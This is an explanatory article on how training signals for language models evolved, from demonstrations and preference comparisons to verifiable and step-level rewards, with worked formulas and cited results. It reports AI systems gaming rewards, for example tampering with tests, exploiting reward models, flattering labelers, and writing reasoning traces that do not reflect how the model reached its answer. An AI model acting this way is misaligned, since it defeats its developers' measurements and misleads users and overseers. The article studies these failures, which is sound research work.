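# How the training signal for language models changed: from human examples and preferences to step-level rewards and reasoning traces

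## Training signals and what reliability means

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text produces a passage. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token a little better. They then train it further to make it useful. This requires training signals, also called supervision signals, which are any information that marks some outputs as better than others.

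### From prediction to assistance

A pretrained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not a reply. According to Fortune (2022), a user who asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back more phrases like the request. In *Lecture 1* of his course, Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush and goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's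 instructions.

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. Suppose an example contains the line "25% of 40 is 10", and the model gives the final "10" a probability of 0.6. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.51. If an update raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The loss for a whole response is the sum of these terms, so training penalizes the model for departing from the example's wording in the same way as for departing from its arithmetic.

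In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses without needing examples to copy. A person or a program gives each response a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The model is called the policy in this role because it turns a situation (the text so far) into probabilities over actions (the next piece of text). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the idea with a thermostat that learns by trial and error when to switch on the heater. Training a language model is usually harder in one respect, because the model receives a single reward for a complete response. Working out which of perhaps thousands of tokens led to that reward is called the problem of credit assignment.

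People cannot score millions of responses, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. When the judgements are comparisons between responses, RL against the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as moving human judgement from individual cases into a reusable evaluator, and warns that a learned score remains a proxy for what the developers want. For some tasks, a program can instead determine the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or running a test suite on the code. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

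Many models now write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can give feedback on the final result only, which is outcome supervision, or on each intermediate step, which is process supervision. A reward model trained on outcome feedback is an outcome reward model (ORM), and one trained on process feedback is a process reward model (PRM). The distinction also applies to demonstrations. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) classifies fine-tuning on human-written worked solutions as process-based, because every step is a training target. Fine-tuning on the answer alone would be outcome-based.

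### One shirt, four signals

A shop offers a $40 shirt at 25% off, and the customer then uses a $5 coupon. The discount is $10, so the sale price is $30, and the coupon brings it down to $25. A model might instead write "25% of 40 is 15, so 25". It takes off $5 too much for the discount and forgets the $5 coupon, so the two mistakes cancel and the total is correct.

A written demonstration is a correct worked solution, supplied by a person or, often now, by another model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on it raises the probability of "10" after "25% of 40 is", which leaves less for the wrong answer, "15". Nobody has to look at the flawed solution, and the training data don't record what is wrong with it.

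For a comparison, a labeler reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The flawed solution should lose to the correct one, provided the labeler reads the working as well as the totals. The reward model learns only from the labeler's choice, which doesn't mention the 15 or the coupon. If the flawed solution is instead compared with "25% of 40 is 10, so 30", which contains one fewer mistake but ends on the wrong price, two careful labelers could disagree.

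A final-answer check compares each solution's answer with the correct answer, 25. It gives 1 to the solution that answers 25 and 0 to the one that answers 30, so the solution with two mistakes scores higher than the solution with one. If most other attempts at the question fail, RL will then raise the probability of the whole rewarded response, including the false line. The same reasoning can give wrong answers on other problems. With a $60 shirt, a quarter off really is $15, so a model that forgets the coupon answers $45 when the customer pays $40.

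Under step-level labeling, a person or a PRM marks "25% of 40 is 15" as wrong. This is the only one of the four signals that locates the error, but it requires someone competent to read the solution. The labels also don't identify every error separately. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators for the first major mistake and counted every step from there as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) likewise supervised only up to the first wrong step. Both schemes would therefore mark the 15 as the error and would not separately label the missing coupon.

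### Five meanings of "reliable"

People who call a model reliable may have any of five properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

Most benchmarks measure how often a model's final answer is right. This is easy to measure when each problem has one known answer. In GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues used, every answer is an integer, so a program can check for an exact match. The flawed shirt solution passes this check because only its final answer is compared.

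A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues measure this with trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake, according to human annotators. They report it separately from final-answer error because a developer who knows the right answers can easily filter out wrong ones, but this filter misses bad arguments for right answers, which may then reach a student.

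Truthfulness with calibrated confidence concerns both what a model asserts and the confidence it states. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the error is 0.20. A model can be badly calibrated even if it is usually right, and a model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

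Resistance to reward hacking depends on both the model and its training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts without improving the intended outcome. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests it has to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested a range of models on tasks with tools and found exploit rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without prior SFT. DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, had a rate of 0.6%. The contrast suggests that RL on imperfect rewards can teach models to exploit them, but it comes from one model family under one protocol, and *EvalSafetyGap* does not draw a general rule from it.

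Finally, a user or auditor may want reasoning that a person can inspect. Readable text helps, as in the shirt solution, where a reader can spot the 15. But a readable trace may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer, and then reading it carefully is of limited use. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step influenced the answer and tested whether the text alone reveals the influential steps. The text revealed them reasonably well in incorrect responses and hardly at all in correct ones.

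A training signal can improve one of these properties and harm another. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B with RL that rewarded only correct answers, then tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose, but so did average confidence, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the reward, which depends only on how much probability the policy puts on correct responses. Unless something else favours uncertainty, the best-scoring policy puts all its probability on a single response.

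Researchers disagree about whether developers can fix this without losing accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a second term to the reward, the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reports that accuracy and calibration both improved. When Ma and colleagues ran that method on the AIME problems, calibration improved but accuracy fell noticeably below that of answer-only training. They get better results by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

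Inspectable reasoning can conflict with accuracy in a similar way. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When a model changed its answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. Training two models on correctness alone raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points and made them mention the hint 1.8 points less often. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for traces that other models could follow to the same conclusion made it mention the hint 4.1 points more often but lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. These shifts are small and come from one test of faithfulness, but they run in opposite directions for the two rewards, which is consistent with a real trade-off.

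### Three eras, 2017 to 2026

The training method later used for chatbots began in 2017, when researchers trained agents on human comparisons of the agents' behaviour in Atari games. The researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019. InstructGPT combined human demonstrations with comparisons in March 2022, and ChatGPT followed later that year.

In 2022, researchers showed that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. By May 2023, Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues had each trained reward models on human labels for such steps.

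The era of reasoning models began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. In January 2025, DeepSeek publicly made the case, with DeepSeek-R1, for large-scale RL on answers that a program can check. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that training after pretraining, including RL, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026 (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*).

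Developers added each new signal to the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through SFT, and its last stage mixed checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. In *Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) take a pretrained model through eight stages: SFT, then RL on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. They order the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward. Answer checks and code tests come early. The preference reward, which they consider the most vulnerable to hacking, comes last so that the policy spends the least time training against it. Only this final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

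The source of the demonstrations has changed more than their function. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, and the fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation and fine-tuned on 9 million examples from public datasets, where other language models had written many of the responses.

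## The case for human examples and comparisons

For many useful tasks, nobody can write the goal down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation would often produce a robot that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. But a cook can demonstrate the task, and even someone who can't cook can tell good scrambled eggs from bad ones. The same is true of many writing tasks. One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. It is hard to imagine a program that could judge such a story well, but most readers could say which of two versions they prefer.

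Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this observation into a general argument that rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If both hold, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves, though Leike and colleagues do not promise that the approach will succeed. They admit that yes-or-no questions can be an exception to the second assumption, but expect it to hold again if the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

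Leike and colleagues also argue that judgements can take a system further than demonstrations can. A demonstrator has to know which actions lead to success, so the system inherits the demonstrator's solution to the credit assignment problem, along with its limits. A judge looks only at the outcome and leaves RL to find the actions. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended it, so a program that only copied human players would have been unlikely to find it.

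### What examples can teach

Advocates of comparisons still begin with examples. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for each token. A model that drove this loss as low as possible over a large dataset would write just as its demonstrators do, with the same proportion of good and bad answers.

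Developers also have to choose how to average the loss across examples. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes two stages of SFT. In the first, every token counts equally, so a response of 10,000 tokens has a hundred times the weight of one with 100. Using only this stage made the model markedly worse at giving short outputs for long inputs. The second stage averages the loss within each conversation before averaging across conversations, so long and short responses have equal weight. Adding it restored the lost performance.

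Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, list three reasons why imitation falls short of what people want. The loss treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every example in the dataset, including the poor ones. Finally, the model always continues the demonstrator's text in training but continues its own text in use, so an early slip can lead it into situations that no example covers.

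In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add a case where faithful imitation is the wrong goal. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but should not assert it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a reason to ask people to compare responses rather than score them directly. To check whether comparisons lose useful information, they also trained reward models on the true rewards of simulated tasks. In robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than these exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

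RL needs a number for each response, however, so the comparisons have to be converted into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

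To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that had already gone through SFT and added a layer that outputs a single number. They then trained it on human choices with the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a score gap into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the opposite order. Adding the same constant to every score would change nothing, so Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point themselves, at the average score of human-written summaries.

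Christiano and colleagues tested this idea on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real reward from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents came close to ordinary RL with the true reward on the robotics tasks. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the RL agent it was compared with, because labelers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real human feedback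 came from a single run, so small differences in performance are weak evidence.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of their time. This is the clearest case for judging over demonstrating, because anyone could see which of two attempts was closer to a backflip, even though steering the robot's joints through one would have been difficult.

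The timing of the comparisons mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the reward model was never trained on the behaviour that the agent developed later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies were very long.

### Training against the score

The next step is to train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the score alone. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

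R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability the policy assigns to response y, π₀(y) is the probability the SFT model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward model scores a response at 2.0 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to produce it as the SFT model was, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. With β at 0.1, the final reward is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

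The KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. This matters because a policy trained too hard against a reward model ends up with high scores for text that people like less.

The standard algorithm for this step was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response and receives its reward. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The difference between the result and the expectation is the advantage, A. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. For each token it maximizes

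min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, the policy gains nothing more from a good token once that token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Clipping therefore limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift over the whole of training.

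### The summarization experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tried the full procedure on Reddit posts, whose authors often add a short summary. They kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models on them. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained reward models and ran PPO. They evaluated each model by how often labelers preferred its summary to the one by the post's author.

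Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only gone through SFT. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. It had learned to write longer summaries, which could account for some of its success, but labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. On news articles, it almost matched a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on news summaries, although its own fine-tuning had included none.

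These results don't establish that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. The SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, while the comparisons took trained labelers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their experiment shows that training on people's judgements can make a model's summaries much better than the examples it started from, as Leike and colleagues had predicted, but not how well a model trained on carefully written examples would have done. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the procedure and its basic result on openly available models of several sizes.

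### From one task to any instruction

InstructGPT applied the same steps to prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into a test interface. After SFT, labelers ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. PPO used another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

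RL made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit this decline, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the RL stage. This prevented most of it without making the responses less popular with labelers.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of cases, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions, so these figures combine the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model that had only gone through SFT on the demonstrations, which is a better test of what the comparisons added. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain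 GPT-3, though that figure leaves out the labelers' wages.

Two labelers chose the same response about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. To check that the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labelers did. However, both groups came from the same vendors, and the training labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, not with "human values" in general.

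### Leaving out the reward model

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome because developers have to train a reward model, then run it alongside the policy, the SFT model and the value function while the policy generates new responses. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons.

Their derivation starts from the same goal, a high reward minus a KL penalty. Mathematicians already knew which policy achieves this goal best:

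π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy takes the probabilities of the SFT model and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so it is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for all responses to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

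loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

In effect, the policy becomes its own reward model, and a response's score depends on how much more likely it has become since SFT. At the start of training, the policy and the SFT model are identical, so the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted preference rises to 67%. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

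"Direct Preference Optimization" compared DPO with PPO on Reddit summaries. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The evidence is thinner for dialogue, because the only PPO-trained model tested there did no better than the pretrained model. The researchers used best-of-N as a stand-in for PPO, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model ranked highest. None of their models had more than 6 billion parameters.

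DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent shows that training can go wrong when feedback does not keep up with the policy. DPO also removes the separate reward model, which Leike and colleagues valued because people can study it to learn what the policy is being trained to do. However, a separate reward model must also be validated, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that any update to it changes the target for all later training.

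### How much of this survives in 2026

Like Amazon's Rufus-Air, Nemotron 3 Super still went through SFT. It was trained on more than 7 million samples, most of them generated by other language models. NVIDIA started with 565 financial questions written by experts and automatically expanded them into more than 366,000 question–answer pairs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, names two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, as the main source of the family's SFT tasks and responses. The limits that a model inherits from its examples therefore now come largely from other models.

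Human comparisons have kept a more direct role. Nemotron 3 Super's training ends with a separate RLHF stage, and its reward model learned partly from newly collected human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how a similar reward model works: it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them, instead of only outputting a number. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a specialist chat model through several rounds of RLHF, looking for weaknesses after each round and collecting data to address them. The main model then learned from this specialist. NVIDIA also had to build a bigger reward model because more capable policies increasingly exploited the old one.

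These recipes now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO scores each response against other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a value function. Nemotron 3 Ultra still uses PPO's clipping in the stage where the main model learns from the specialists.

DPO is now used for narrower purposes. *Thomson* (2026) uses it to prepare a model for RL on research tasks, with pairs that contrast, for example, searching for information first with answering straight away. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses it on pairs sorted by whether the answer was correct, without human preferences. Most of these examples come from NVIDIA, which publishes its recipes in unusual detail, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models.

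### Do labelers reward appearance?

The main objection to comparisons is that the answer a labeler prefers may not be the correct one. A labeler can see length, fluency and a confident tone at a glance, but checking a fact or a calculation takes time and sometimes expertise. A model trained on such choices may learn to produce answers that merely look good, or to flatter the labeler, which is known as sycophancy.

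Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from the method's own advocates. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model they tested this way scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had a stronger bias towards length than people did. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect this happened because they had told labelers to reward humility about what a model knows, and hedging looks like humility. Most of their comparisons were also each judged by only one labeler, so there was often nobody to catch a careless choice.

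Advocates can reply that training labelers carefully reduces the problem. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Their labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The resulting reward models also responded to some errors of substance. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, making it false but just as fluent, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time.

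A more basic reply is that most requests have no better signal. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, while classification and question answering, which programs can often mark, made up about 18%. Automatic marking worked poorly for summarization, which is also open-ended. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained on feedback. Optimizing for ROUGE also produced worse summaries than optimizing for the reward model.

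Developers still use human preferences when the work is long and has no single right answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write a marking scheme for each research question, and rewarded schemes that ranked reports the way people had. On new reports, these schemes matched people's choices about 65% of the time, which is still far from reliable but better than the 60% for schemes from models that had only imitated existing ones.

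The reply is convincing for stories, summaries and advice, where quality is largely a matter of readers' judgement. It is weaker where readers can miss errors in an answer. A labeler has to check two long proofs line by line to choose correctly between them, so the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing begins to fail. Leike and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and proposed training AI assistants to help people evaluate the next, more capable system. The proposal's success depends on whether people can trust the assistants' judgements.

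## The case for checking every step

When a labeler compares two long proofs, the only feedback the reward model receives is which one the labeler chose. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. Its advocates argue that this shows where a solution went wrong and rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also value it for tasks whose results come too late to use as feedback.

### Trust without waiting for results

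Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argue that people could come to trust AI systems in the same way.

Training an outcome-based system adjusts all its parts together to improve a final score, while in a process-based system people break the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a process-based system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias or with participants unlike that person, and summarize the rest. People can demonstrate and judge these short subtasks long before anyone knows whether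 the supplements helped.

Stuhlmüller and Byun have in mind tasks such as predicting the effects of vaccines over decades or making AI policy, for which data on results are expensive or impossible to collect. Data on what keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation are much easier to get. AI trained only on results would therefore tend to improve faster at engagement and persuasion than at long-term planning.

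They also worry about imperfect measures of success, which do not fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. A capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. Suppose a company trains an AI adviser on its business returns. The adviser learns whatever looks good in hindsight, including tricks nobody would have approved. A process-based adviser instead learns to propose actions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges in advance to be good.

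The idea has since spread under other names. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, discussed it in an essay on how developers might align very powerful AI and credited it mainly to Paul Christiano. A newer name is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system learns only from an overseer's approval of its next step, but the overseer considers the long term when giving that approval.

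Lightman and colleagues argue for checking every step in mathematics. On a hard problem, most of a model's attempts contain an error. If 19 attempts in 20 fail, marking one more as a failure adds little information, and a reward model trained on such marks has to work out by itself which steps were wrong, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Marking the first error, say at step seven, solves much of that problem directly. It need not take much more work, because without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

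Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that outcome-based training has tended to win. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones and performed much better on standard tests. Even when a system starts with meaningful parts, tuning them all together for a given measure will almost always raise its score on that measure, and the parts soon lose their separate meanings. A commenter on Ought's post suggested using scarce human supervision to specify the desired outcome better rather than to design and improve complex procedures. Checking every step depends heavily on whether people can break long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call the fundamental problem. Mathematics is a favourable test because written solutions already come in steps.

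### How a process reward model works

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model that reads a problem and a solution and, at the end of each step, gives the probability that the step is correct. Its training loss is

loss = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

where yₜ is 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and rₜ is the PRM's probability. If the PRM gives a wrong step 0.90, that step adds 2.30 to the loss. At 0.40 it adds 0.51, and at 0.05 only 0.05. Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM to predict each label as an ordinary token, so one pass through a solution scores all its steps.

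Choosing between whole solutions, as in best-of-N, requires a single score for each. One option is to multiply the step scores. A solution with steps scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 then gets 0.37, mostly because of the doubtful third step. But a solution with ten sound steps at 0.95 each gets only 0.60, because multiplying penalizes longer solutions. Taking the minimum step score instead gives 0.40 for the short solution and 0.95 for the long one.

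The two rules can rank the solutions differently. If the doubtful step had scored 0.70, the short solution's product would be 0.65, higher than the product of the long solution's ten sound steps. Under the minimum rule, the long solution would still win, 0.95 to 0.70.

Neither rule is right in every case. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors, and a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But if the PRM never gives an obvious step more than 0.95, the product is lower for a solution that spells out such steps, even when they are all correct. The minimum does not reflect how many steps are doubtful. If the lowest score is 0.60, the minimum is 0.60 whether one step has that score or five do, although the product of five such scores is only about 0.08.

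Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and scoring it by the minimum. They used a PRM to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a dataset considerably harder than GSM8K. The product led to a right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as wrong instead of right, the minimum did slightly better.

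### Who marks the steps?

Human labelers can mark steps directly. Lightman and colleagues asked labelers to mark a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. To qualify, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels, and few research groups can afford to collect that many.

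*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with repeated attempts to finish the solution. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and uses a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random samples, to measure it. The method cuts a solution off after the step, has a language model called the completer finish it eight times, and compares the eight answers with the known one. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Its "hard" label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

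The method improved results modestly without any human labels. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each MATH problem from a version of DeepSeek-67B. Picking one with their PRM gave a correct answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 45.4% for a majority vote. They also used the PRM's scores as rewards at the end of each step in PPO. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for PPO with an ORM.

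Making eight attempts from every step takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. The completer starts from the midpoint. If any attempt succeeds, the method assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second; if all fail, it searches the first half. For a solution with 16 steps and eight attempts each time, this takes about 32 attempts instead of 128. OmegaPRM also saves the attempts and searches some of them for errors, giving priority to those that failed from a promising position. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million labels this way. However, a single misleading result can send the search into the wrong half.

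### A chance of success is not correctness

Misleading results are common because the completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. In the shirt problem, suppose a solution begins "25% of 40 is 15" and the completer finishes it eight times. Six attempts subtract $15 and the $5 coupon to get $20. The other two leave out the coupon and get $25, the correct price. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so training with hard labels treats the false statement as a good step.

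On hard problems, correct steps can be labeled wrong. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time after a correct step, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight attempts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0. A wrong step has the same chance of a 0 if the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time. The label therefore depends on the completer's skill, the difficulty of the remaining work and luck, as well as on whether the step is correct.

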